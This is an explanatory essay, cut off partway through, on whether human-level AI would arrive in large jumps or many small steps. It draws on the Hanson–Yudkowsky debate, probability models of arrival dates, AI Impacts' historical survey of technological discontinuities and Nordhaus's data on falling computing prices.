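# How suddenly human-level AI and robots would arrive, and what the history of computing suggests

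## Chunkiness and difficulty are different questions

Human-level AI usually means AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. A human-level robot could do nearly any manual job, in ordinary surroundings such as kitchens and building sites, for about the cost of hiring a person. Exact definitions vary. Most public debate about such machines is about when they would arrive. A second debate, less familiar outside the field, is about whether they would follow a long run of weaker but useful machines or whether a large part of the ability would appear at once.

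People who expect human-level AI and robots to arrive gradually often appeal to the history of computing. They say computers became fast, cheap and useful through many modest improvements, and that AI and robots will do the same. Testing that claim requires separating it from claims about when they will arrive. The two are easily confused because "gradual" sounds like "slow" and "sudden" sounds like "soon".

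Whether a project becomes useful all at once or gradually doesn't determine how long it takes. Nobody can drive across a bridge until the last span is in place, while a road under repair gets better stretch by stretch. Either kind of job can be short or long. Two people can lay planks over a stream in an afternoon, but a suspension bridge may take ten years. Filling the potholes in one street takes a week, but paving a country takes generations.

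The difficulty of a capability is how much work, and so how much expected time, it will take to reach. Chunkiness is how much of the total progress comes from a few large steps rather than many small ones. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls it "lumpiness". Gradualists expect a capability to arrive through many modest steps, with useful weaker versions first. They may still expect human-level AI within three years, as long as the systems of next year and the year after are recognisably on the way to it.

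Human-level AI could be near or far, and its arrival could be sudden or gradual, which gives four possible futures. If it is near and sudden, it could arrive before most people have seen anything that prepares them for it. If it is far and sudden, decades of impressive but narrow demonstrations might pass before a discovery leads to it within a year. If it is near and gradual, each new generation of systems would take over a little more work, and the first to match people would be only slightly better than the one before. Hanson defended the fourth combination, far and gradual, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies how and when advanced AI might arrive. He put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several, and thought it unlikely to come without much warning. Either claim could be right even if the other is wrong,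 because a smooth graph of computer performance doesn't show what level would match human ability, and a hard problem may be solved without partial solutions coming first.

### Where the dispute comes from

In late 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, argued in a long series of blog posts about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. UberTool plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

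The nearest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system, with the stated aim of using better tools to make better tools. Engelbart saw where computing was going long before most people did, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, since most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools fed back too weakly into whatever determined most of the team's performance. From the start, Yudkowsky thought that a few large improvements to a mind could be decisive, while Hanson thought it would take many small ones.

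Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. The audience split almost evenly. The word "chunky" comes from Hanson's summary afterwards, *Debating Yudkowsky*, which said the key issue was "how chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. He meant insights about thinking in general, not about thinking on particular topics. He excluded the advantages that any AI has over a brain, such as running on silicon or having code that it can edit, because every competing team would have those too.

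People who expected a jump came to rely on two claims, that an AI would improve itself and that insights about intelligence come in large pieces. Either claim could be true without the other. A self-improving system might progress gradually through many small edits, and one large insight might produce a jump without any self-improvement.

Yudkowsky pressed the second possibility after AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without using human knowledge of the game and outplayed the versions that had used it. He took this as evidence for his side because the gain was very fast and involved no self-improving AI. Hanson replied in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, a post of March 2018, that one large earthquake should not much change estimates of how earthquakes are distributed in general, and one large research gain should not much change the estimate for AI. He allowed that two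 in a row would be stronger evidence. His reply works if the general distribution is already well known, but less well if the dispute is over whether AI belongs with other kinds of innovation.

Hanson's plainest definition is in the same post, where he calls progress unusually lumpy when it arrives in fewer and larger packages than innovation normally does. The definition allows for some large steps, and Hanson accepted that nuclear weapons and the origin of humans may have been big single innovations. But he held that most of the value in innovation comes from small ones.

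A year later, *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) distinguished another sense of lumpiness. The technologist Eric Drexler had argued that advanced AI would consist of many specialised services, often from different firms, rather than one agent that does everything. Hanson pointed out that this is a claim about the lumpiness of tasks, meaning how much work it is efficient to put inside one system. The lumpiness of innovation, which is what chunkiness means here, is how much improvement comes in one step. A single system that does everything could grow out of thousands of small advances, and one large advance could improve a thousand specialised services at once.

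### Why many steps make an early surprise unlikely

Hanson told AI Impacts that most people accept that the average expected wait for human-level AI could be long, but worry that it could come early. He argued that the chance of this depends heavily on chunkiness. If everything arrives in one lump and the average wait is two centuries, each year, including the next, carries a 1-in-200 chance. That is a high probability for an event of this size, and Hanson granted that in this case people had better start preparing. If the same two centuries consist of many separate advances, those that come faster than expected tend to offset those that come slower. Hanson said the total would then be about two centuries, give or take 10%.

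A simple model illustrates how strong the effect is, though its numbers are not estimates. In the model, human-level AI requires N steps of equal size, completed one after another. Each step has an exponential waiting time, so the chance of finishing it in the next month is the same however long people have already worked on it. The average total time is 20 years whatever N is, so each step takes 20/N years on average.

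For an exponential wait the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, equals the mean. The variances of independent steps add up, which gives a total variance of N × (20/N)², or 400/N, and a spread of 20/√N years. To finish within five years, researchers must complete all N steps in a period when they would normally complete N/4. The chance of this is

P = 1 − e^(−N/4) × [1 + (N/4) + (N/4)²/2! + … + (N/4)^(N−1)/(N−1)!].

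| Number of equal steps | Spread around the 20-year mean | Chance of arrival within 5 years, no steps done yet | Same chance, if any number of finished steps is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 22% | 22% |
| 4 | 10 years | 1.9% | 25% |
| 16 | 5 years | 0.0005% | 25% |

The third column illustrates Hanson's argument. Every row has the same difficulty, 20 years on average, but the chance of an early surprise falls from more than one in five to about one in 200,000 as the number of steps increases. In this model, the spread is a tenth of the mean only when N is 100, so Hanson's "10%" implies that he was picturing roughly a hundred comparable steps or more.

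The fourth column is the trouble with the argument. Everything so far assumes that people know they are at the beginning. Take the four-step case and suppose that three of the steps are already behind us. One step remains, with an average wait of five years, and the chance of arrival within five years is 63%. Someone who has no idea how many steps are done has to average over all the possibilities, and the average comes to about 25% whether there are four steps or sixteen. Five years of work covers a quarter of the path on average, so roughly a quarter of the places where the researchers might now be standing are within reach of the end. (Such a person no longer expects a 20-year wait, of course, since on average a good part of the road lies behind. That accounts for some of the rise.)

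Even with small steps, the arrival date is also hard to predict without knowing roughly how much work there is. Suppose there are still sixteen steps, none of them done, but the average total time is equally likely to be 5 years or 35 years. The overall average is still 20 years, but the chance of arrival within five years becomes about 27%, nearly all of it from the 5-year case.

Hanson conceded in the interview that if people have no idea how close they are to the threshold, the moment of crossing it stays fairly random even when the steps are small. But he denied that people are so ignorant. If the field is about halfway, and getting there took many years, he argued, then covering the other half in the next five is much less likely than a constant yearly chance would imply. In the model, with eight of sixteen steps done, the average remaining wait is ten years and the chance of finishing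 within five is about 5%, compared with 39% for a single lump with the same average wait.

Hanson's argument therefore depends mainly on the claim to know how far the field is from human-level AI. For this he relied on people who had spent a long time in AI research. They have seen many problems and techniques, and they can list the simplifying assumptions that made a success like AlphaGo possible. He thought newcomers see a machine do one impressive thing and conclude that it can soon do everything, as people did in the 1960s when they supposed that a machine able to play chess could do anything. His warning is reasonable, but it is expert judgement about difficulty, a different kind of evidence from the record of small steps in past innovation, and that record cannot replace it. A reader who distrusts these researchers' sense of how far away human-level AI is can accept everything Hanson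 says about lumpiness and still think an early arrival quite possible.

The model also treats its steps as independent, so finishing one does not speed up the next. The 2008 quarrel was about whether that holds for AI, which might help with the research that improves it.

### Putting a number on chunkiness

Real steps are not equal, and the wiki page *Lumpiness* raises the question of how uneven a distribution has to be before it counts as lumpy. Nearly every record of innovation contains a few large advances and many small ones. Without a measure of lumpiness, people can argue either side from the same data by pointing to the large advances or the small ones.

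The effective number of steps measures the chunkiness in dispute. It is one divided by the sum of the squares of each step's share of total progress. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Ten equal steps give an effective number of 10, and a single step that does everything gives 1. If one step is worth half the gain and ten others are worth a twentieth each, the squares add up to 0.25 + 10 × 0.0025 = 0.275, so the effective number is about 3.6. Progress over those eleven steps is about as chunky as it would be over three or four equal ones. Squaring gives large steps more weight. If one step were worth nine tenths of the gain and a hundred others shared the rest equally, the effective number would be only 1.2, despite there being 101 steps.

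The measure can also be used in the model of waiting times. If each step takes time in proportion to its share of the progress, the spread around a 20-year mean is 20 divided by the square root of the effective number, or about 10.5 years for the mixed case. That proportionality is a strong assumption, because a few people made some large advances quickly, while some small ones took a decade of tedious work.

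Hanson proposed measuring lumpiness by citations, the number of times later papers refer to an earlier one. He drew on a paper in *Science* which reported that citation counts follow nearly the same curve in most disciplines, once each count is divided by the average for that field and year. Hanson argued that if machine learning research were much lumpier than other research, its citations should be more concentrated too, and he expected that they were not. Within days he added that the test could fail if citations follow the rank of an advance within its field rather than its size. The curve would then look the same everywhere, even if the biggest advance in one field was much larger than the biggest in another. He thought this unlikely, but offered no evidence against it. *Lumpiness* raises a different worry, that a runaway improvement might need only an ordinary amount of lumpiness. If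 so, finding that machine learning is a typical field would settle less than Hanson hoped.

### How small steps can produce a sudden result

An effective number depends on what is being counted, and the steps in building a machine need not match the steps in its performance. A reader of Hanson's 2018 post gave the standard example. The first nuclear bomb depended on many small improvements, none of which alone raised the maximum yield of a nuclear device, but together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT.

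How suddenly performance rises depends on how the parts combine. Suppose a product has sixteen parts. If each part adds a sixteenth of the final performance, performance climbs in sixteen small steps. If the product works only when all sixteen are present, performance stays at zero until the last part is added, then jumps to its full value. The research is identical in both cases, with an effective number of 16. Measured by performance, the effective number is 16 for the first product and 1 for the second. *Lumpiness* describes a similar case in AI, where many small insights change very little until one of them acts like a missing gear. Hanson mostly offers evidence that AI research consists of small contributions, and that evidence does not rule this case out.

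*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an online essay on how these arguments developed, argues that the bomb is an exception because most technologies give fairly good results with some of their parts missing. If people can do something well after a year of work, they can usually do it slightly less well after nine tenths of a year. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows. The arquebus came next and was easier to use and did more damage, but it fired slowly and inaccurately. Muskets and rifles followed. Individual inventions appeared quickly, but the weapon as a whole improved continuously.

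The essay allows two kinds of exception. In the first, physics permits no intermediate stage. A fission chain reaction, for example, will not happen until a whole set of achievements is in place, however many people are working on it. In the second, so few people are trying that a small group can make several breakthroughs in a row before anyone else makes one. Powered flight belongs mostly to the second kind but partly to the first, since there is not much between a glider and an aeroplane. The essay doubts that neglect could explain a jump to human-level AI, because slightly worse versions would be valuable and somebody would probably build and sell them. Intelligence might still resemble a chain reaction, with some threshold below which very little works. Past innovation can show that such thresholds are uncommon, but not whether intelligence has one. The essay cites a survey by AI Impacts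 as finding these thresholds mainly where physical facts impose them.

This complicates the argument about early surprise. For the sixteen-part product that works only when complete, the completion time still clusters around its mean of twenty years, with a spread of five. Someone inside the project who could count the finished parts would seldom be badly wrong about the date, but someone outside who could see only what the product did would see no progress for about twenty years and then all of it at once. Hanson's argument is about surprise over the date, and it requires the research to have many steps. Gradualism also requires the intermediate stages to be useful.

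### Sudden, or only fast

Some progress that looks sudden is only fast. A discontinuity is a single advance that puts a measure well above its earlier trend, and its size is the number of years of past progress gained at once. If the best machine's score on a test has risen 10 points a year for a decade, a new machine that beats the record by 60 points makes six years of progress in one step. For a quantity that has doubled every year, an eightfold leap is three doublings, or three years of progress.

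A slope change is a lasting rise in the rate of progress. Suppose scores on the same test start rising by 30 points a year instead of 10. After three years the record is 60 points above the old trend, as it was after the jump, but no machine was far ahead of the one before it. Someone who compares only the start and end of the period can't tell a slope change from a jump, but people living through a slope change get repeated warnings. The faster progress also continues, whereas after a discontinuity progress may return to the old rate or stop for a while.

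*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses "discontinuous" for a sudden change in either capability or its rate of improvement. Separating the two is more useful here because the evidence for them differs. One data point is enough to show a jump in capability, but detecting a change in the rate takes several, and a run of good luck can be mistaken for such a change.

The essay's larger purpose is to distinguish discontinuous progress from progress that is continuous but very fast. Its example is world economic output over ten thousand years. The figures can fit a single curve of continuously accelerating growth, even though the industrial revolution looks sudden on a chart that long. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose usage the essay adopts, expects AI to continue that curve, with powerful systems arriving before very powerful ones, probably by some years. Progress would still be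 continuous by his definition if the gap were only months.

Gradual progress is therefore less reassuring than it seems. A capability could pass through twenty useful intermediate stages in eighteen months. Every stage would be visible, but laws, firms and training courses might not adapt to any of them in time. How much warning people get depends on both the number of stages and the time between them, and chunkiness determines only the number.

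### What depends on chunkiness

Hanson cared most about how much warning there would be. Bergal (2019), one of the two people who interviewed him for AI Impacts, reported his view that there will be a lot of warning if progress is not lumpy. He argued that if weaker versions of dangerous systems will fail in visible ways, most of the work of making those systems safe can wait until there are concrete designs to examine. He compared early efforts to setting people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war or social media addiction. If instead the whole thing may appear at one time and place, the only chance to influence it comes beforehand, and since nobody knows the date, the work has to start now. Hanson called that reasoning perfectly plausible given the scenario, but he doubted the scenario itself. Years later, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he was still asking why early work on controlling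 AI should be especially valuable if AI is not unusually lumpy.

Difficulty matters to this argument too, although Hanson's example partly obscures this. The year 1000 was a bad time to study nuclear war because nuclear weapons were more than nine centuries away. If they had been fifteen years away and certain to arrive in small stages, starting early would have looked sensible, since it takes time to train people and build a field. Hanson also said that the time needed to build a field has to match the time until someone needs it.

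Chunkiness also affects how far one team can get ahead of the rest. Hanson wrote that a team might jump far ahead of its rivals if it finds a large step rather than a small one. In 2008 he had listed "lumpy design" as one of fifteen things that make competitors' results differ widely. The more quality depends on a few crucial choices, the further the best competitor can pull ahead. Unequal resources also widen the gap, while leaked information and shared standards narrow it because they let rivals copy what works.

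In a conversation written up by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation, Hanson observed that in prehistory the first group with an innovation could sometimes win outright, because other groups could neither copy it nor benefit from it through trade. Early humans gained such an advantage over other species. For most of human history since then, the first to innovate have done well without taking everything. A large step therefore gives a lasting lead only if the team that takes it can keep others from copying it.

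By 2023, in *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson was arguing that a runaway leader would require three separate conditions, each quite rare. The advance would have to be very lumpy, it would have to improve abilities broadly, and one project would have to keep it secret for a long time. One reader objected that the first two probably go together, because a system able to improve itself might advance both quickly and across the board. If so, the combination is far more likely than multiplying three small chances would suggest. Secrecy would still be a separate condition, and an advance that rivals can copy in a few months is worth little unless the leader can do something decisive in that time.

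## Sudden jumps in the history of technology

If technology has rarely advanced in large steps, that is some reason to expect AI and robots to arrive through small ones. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept extending until 2020, aimed to find out how rare large steps are and what kinds of technology produce them. It searched fields from pyramids to particle accelerators for single advances that put some measure of technology many years ahead of its earlier trend.

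### Turning an advance into years

The researchers first collected candidate examples of sudden jumps. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs, and offered a reward for suggestions. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* put the reward at $50 to $500 for a strong example. They received about ninety suggestions.

The researchers needed something to measure for each candidate they investigated. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of the cotton gin, a machine that pulls the seeds out of cotton. One could measure the pounds of cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or the number of injured workers. The researchers often chose whichever measure they could find figures for.

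They then worked out the earlier rate of progress. They assumed that progress had been either linear, adding the same amount each year, or exponential, multiplying by the same factor each year, unless the data clearly showed otherwise. If progress sped up, they treated the new rate as the trend only after two fast advances in a row.

They measured a jump by converting the advance into years of earlier progress and subtracting the years since the previous record. Suppose the record was set five years ago at 600 units and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so subtracting the five years since the last record gives a jump of 95 years. Because of that subtraction, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once has no jump.

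The researchers called a jump of more than ten years "moderate" and one of more than a hundred years "large". They called a jump "robust" if one of them judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point stood out from any plausible continuation of it.

### The case of nuclear weapons

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures each explosive by the kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Gunpowder, dated to about the year 800 in the data, scores 0.5. Hexanitrobenzene, the most powerful explosive by weight before the atomic bomb, dates from 1942 and scores about 1.85. Explosives therefore became 3.7 times as powerful in 1,142 years, doubling about every 605 years.

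Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, scores about 4,500, even though its weight includes the casing and machinery while the older figures count only the explosive. That is about 2,400 times the previous record, or 11.2 doublings. At one doubling every 605 years, the jump equals about 6,800 years of progress, which AI Impacts rounds to 7,000.

The figure depends heavily on the assumed curve. A straight line through the same two early points gives 3.8 million years. AI Impacts also tried other trends, and all of them gave more than three thousand years. The exact number means little, but every estimate is far above a century.

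People usually explain the sudden jump in explosive power that came with the nuclear bomb by the chain reaction, which needs a minimum amount of fissile material to run. AI Impacts points instead to the enormous gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei. The two explanations are compatible. Because the chain reaction needs that minimum, nobody could build a weak nuclear bomb first and improve it, and the energy gap made the first working bomb far more powerful than TNT.

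The first nuclear weapons show no sign of a jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920. The early atomic bombs cost about $16,800 to build for each ton of TNT they could replace, or about $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs made by the end of 1946. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

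### What the search found

The investigation covered 21 case studies and 38 trends. It found 88 jumps of more than ten years, and 39 of those were of more than a century. Eighteen of the trends had no jump, including the only two AI trends (chess and image recognition).

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a post that summarizes the work, gives totals that look different because it counts events, and one event can produce jumps in several trends. The Empire State Building, for instance, produced jumps in four measures of height. Of the 63 events behind the 88 jumps, ten caused large robust jumps, five caused moderate robust ones, and 48 had earlier trends too unclear for the jump to mean much. The post gives the number of trends as 37 in its opening and 38 in its summary, without explaining the difference.

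These are the ten events that caused large robust jumps:

| Event | Measure | Years of progress gained at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | about 2,100 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | about 1,300 |
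| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached by a man-made object | about 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | about 130 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
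| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

Several of these jumps relied on a new physical principle or a new kind of material. Telegraph cables sent messages by electricity instead of by ship, and nuclear weapons used nuclear energy instead of chemical energy. The 1987 superconductor belonged to a family of ceramics that researchers had discovered only the year before.

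Other jumps came from a sudden burst of effort. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and Grace found little reason for this except that its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it a good idea. The ship never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably a sharp rise over earlier spending on explosives research.

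Some jumps happened in measures that had not been anyone's main concern. German forces built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. It fired a small shell and was too inaccurate to hit any target smaller than a city. A shell fired that far also goes very high, so the gun broke the altitude record as a side effect. Artillery makers might have reached that altitude earlier if anyone had wanted to.

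The wider set of 88 jumps has a similar pattern. Sixteen of the 38 trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 jumps each. The other 22 averaged 0.7. The three trends that came closest to overall value for money had none, although Grace warns that they were also the hardest to measure. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people search hard for improvements in the measures they care about most, and there are plenty of small ones to find. This is good evidence that an ability will improve gradually if people already pay for it and work on it. It is less reassuring about side effects, since a jump in explosive power per kilogram, only one feature of a bomb, allowed a single aircraft to destroy a city.

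### Which jumps people could have foreseen

In 1919 aeroplanes were already much faster than ships, but none had been able to fly the distance of about 1,600 miles across the Atlantic without stopping. Once their range reached that distance, years of gradual improvement in speed counted towards the transatlantic record all at once. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour. If it had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The *Daily Mail* had offered a prize for a non-stop crossing, and several teams were competing for it.

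The missile of 1957 was also a large jump that came from gradual progress, and it was predictable in the same way. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start out extremely fast to cross an ocean. The shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aircraft to have made the trip had averaged under 300. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aircraft could have worked out that weapons would become far faster as soon as rockets had the range.

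The second transatlantic telegraph cable shows that a measured jump can overstate how surprising an advance was. The first cable had worked for only a few weeks and took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. The second performed about as well as other good cables of its time. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) argues that a forecaster in the 1860s would not have drawn a line through past message speeds. The sensible questions were how soon engineers could get an ordinary cable working under the ocean and who would pay for another attempt. Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts investigation, concludes that describing how far an advance lay above a trend, which is mostly what AI Impacts did, is a different task from asking how wrong a forecaster would have been.

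Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors were harder to foresee. A few years before nuclear weapons were built, according to AI Impacts, "not even physicists generally thought them possible". AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* adds that the United States tried to build them almost as soon as it realised it could, so they were probably already worth building when scientists discovered the possibility. That left no period in which outsiders could watch a known idea slowly become affordable. Physicists had understood the leading theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 a ceramic superconducted at roughly that limit, which gave about a year's warning before a related one worked above 90 kelvin in 1987.

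A jump may be a sign of faster progress to come. By Grace's count, the rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. After the 1987 discovery, the record temperature for superconductors rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41 before it.

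The first version of a technology is often not much use. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) lists a transatlantic steamship slower than a fast sailing ship, a transatlantic flight that ended in a crash landing, and a laser too dim to photograph for publication. Designers aiming for a milestone sacrifice everything else to reach it. So even a technology that sets a spectacular record may take some time to change much, though Korzekwa also finds that improvement after the first version is usually quick. Nuclear weapons are his clearest exception to the pattern of impractical first versions. The Manhattan Project's scientists were in a hurry, worked in secret and had very little fissile material, so they solved many of the practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa bases these patterns on impressions from his research, and estimates a 50%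 or so chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

### What the count cannot give

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large robust jump. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends, because the researchers had looked for jumps and paid people to suggest them. The true rate could still be higher, because the researchers examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

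The early data are sparse. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, perhaps only because records of other gins have not survived. Columbus's second voyage appears 1,465 years ahead in each of three Atlantic trends, but there were almost no earlier crossings to measure it against. This is why only 20 of the 88 jumps count as robust.

The size of a jump can depend as much on the trend it is measured against as on the invention. The Eiffel Tower was 131 metres taller than the previous record, which is more than 9,000 years of progress on a straight line starting in 10,000 BC, but only 54 years when compared with the buildings of the 1870s and 1880s. The size of Royal Navy warships accounts for 19 of the 88 jumps, but Grace found that all 19 disappear when the trend is a curve of steadily accelerating growth. On the same curve, the *Great Eastern*'s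 lead falls from 400 years to 11 or 13 years.

Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes them look smaller in fast-moving fields. Fat Man's roughly 2,400-fold gain equalled nearly seven thousand years of progress because explosives had improved so slowly. In a field that doubles its performance every two years, the same gain would equal about 22 years and count as moderate. A large jump in that field, of a century or more, would require a single advance of more than a million billion times. So the absence of century-long jumps in a fast-moving field is weak evidence that its progress is smooth.

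### Attempts at a base rate

An unbiased estimate of how often technologies make sudden jumps needs a list drawn up for another purpose. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere used 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology. He read briefly about each and judged for himself whether it had made a sudden jump. He thought that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He considered 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the list.

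Sempere then guessed that about a third of those twelve would pass AI Impacts' test for a large robust jump, which leaves four in fifty, or roughly 10%. To get a yearly rate, he looked at the technologies that had a big jump, excluding printing, and measured the time from 1750, or from the technology's start if that was later, to the jump. The average was 88 years, which implies a chance of about 1% a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.1% a year for a technology if nothing else is known about it. For AI, he raised the chance of a large robust jump to 30%, with a yearly chance of perhaps 2% if it happens at all, and said that he had no principled method for the adjustment.

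A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the two projects had measured different stages of the same filtering process. AI Impacts started with suggestions, dropped the weak ones after a little reading, collected data on the rest and then counted how many passed. Sempere's quick judgements correspond to the early stages, so the researcher's question was how many of his candidates would pass the later ones. Eight technologies were on both lists. Sempere had marked seven of these as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three, all large and robust. That suggests his guess of a third was slightly low, although Sempere answered that eight cases are too few to tell.

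The same researcher raised a harder problem, which is that the list mixes whole fields, such as robotics, with single products, such as condoms. A field contains many technologies, so it will probably include a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. When Sempere split his list into broad and narrow entries, both groups had the same share of big jumps (24%), but the broad group had a larger share of medium-sized ones (29% against 10%). A jump somewhere in AI is therefore much more likely than a jump in any particular ability, and the base rate for "AI" depends on whether the term means the whole field or one ability.

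Another reader objected to the whole exercise, arguing that almost anything looks continuous with enough archives and hindsight, but large European ships would still have shocked the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not explained jumps away like this. He had counted wartime radar as a jump, despite its many successive versions, because it improved so quickly and German submarines became much less effective once the Allies used it. This defence is reasonable, but it means his list mixes sudden jumps with progress that was only very fast, so his 24% is probably too high as an estimate of jumps alone.

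AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes jumps of more than ten years' progress as rare on natural and desirable measures. After the search, Grace wrote that they were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. Sempere's work similarly suggests that a large jump is unlikely in any given year but not extraordinary at some point in a technology's history.

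### How unequal are innovations?

AI Impacts counted only advances that exceeded a threshold. Grace leaves the sizes of all steps, including small ones, as a question for later work, because knowing their distribution would help estimate how often very large steps occur. One of her averages, the share of a trend's progress that came from large robust jumps, is close to a measure of chunkiness. It was 14% in the average trend and 38% in trends that had at least one such jump. If a single step supplies 38% of the progress, the effective number of steps can't be more than about seven, however small the others are. That is far chunkier than the hundred or so equal steps implied by Hanson's estimate for AI. But these are trends in performance, chosen because they looked sudden, and the research behind each jump may have consisted of hundreds of small contributions.

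Hanson's citation test is to check whether citations are more unequal in machine learning than in other fields. He thought the data would show a difference even if the chunkiness had begun only five years earlier, but he did not run the comparison. The *Science* paper reported a common curve across disciplines that is roughly lognormal, meaning the logarithms of the citation counts form a bell curve.

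If citations measured the size of each contribution, the lognormal curve would imply very smooth progress. For N papers whose log citation counts have variance σ², the effective number of steps is N divided by e^(σ²). If σ² were 1, a value chosen only for illustration, a field with 10,000 papers would have about 3,700 effective steps. The top 1% of papers would receive about 9% of the citations, and the most cited paper about a quarter of 1%. A field with 100 papers and the same curve would have only 37 effective steps, so its progress would be chunkier.

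But citations may not be proportional to the size of an advance. Hanson himself worries that they follow rank. They also have a ceiling, because a later paper can cite an earlier one only once. If 1% of a field's papers cite a discovery, the next discovery can't get a thousand times as many citations from that field, however much more valuable it is.

The way citations build up is another reason for doubt. The account that Hanson quoted includes a model in which papers with many citations are more likely to attract new ones, with adjustments for a paper's age and its appeal to other researchers. If scientists in every field choose references this way, the curve that the fields share may partly reflect those habits rather than the sizes of discoveries. The typical distribution in machine learning is therefore weaker evidence against chunky progress than a highly unequal one would have been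 for it.

A few days after proposing the test, Hanson suggested that patents might be more directly relevant. He asked whether the distribution of patent value varies by subject and is more unequal in computer science and AI, but he left the question open. Patent values have no ceiling of the kind that citations have, so they could reflect a thousandfold difference between two patents. But a patent's price depends on its market size and legal protection as well as the technical advance, and many important ideas in machine learning have appeared in open papers that anyone could use.

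## How chunky progress in computing has been

Citations and patents measure innovation only indirectly. Computing has a more direct record, because engineers have timed calculating machines for more than a century and can count the operations a program needs. Hanson holds that computer science and AI have so far followed the usual pattern of many small innovations. The hardware record supports his view, but in algorithms a single idea has sometimes cut the work of solving a problem a millionfold.

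### Hardware: a smooth curve with bends in it

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006. He defined one unit of computing power as that of a person working by hand who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. A computer of 2006 had about two trillion units.

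No single test works for both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus measured early machines by their speed of addition and late ones by suites of demanding programs, then linked the results into one index. To check whether errors had built up, he had a personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion according to the index.

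The table gives his estimates of how fast the inflation-adjusted price of computing power fell. The rates are logarithmic, so 69% a year means the price halves every year.

| Period | Fall in price per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | about 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
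| 1985–1995 | 74% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

The early data are crude, and the estimated growth rate before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another of Nordhaus's methods gives gains of around 3% a year then, roughly the pace of the whole economy. Either way, growth sped up sharply in the 1940s. His statistical test dates the change to 1944 but can't distinguish that year from the years around it.

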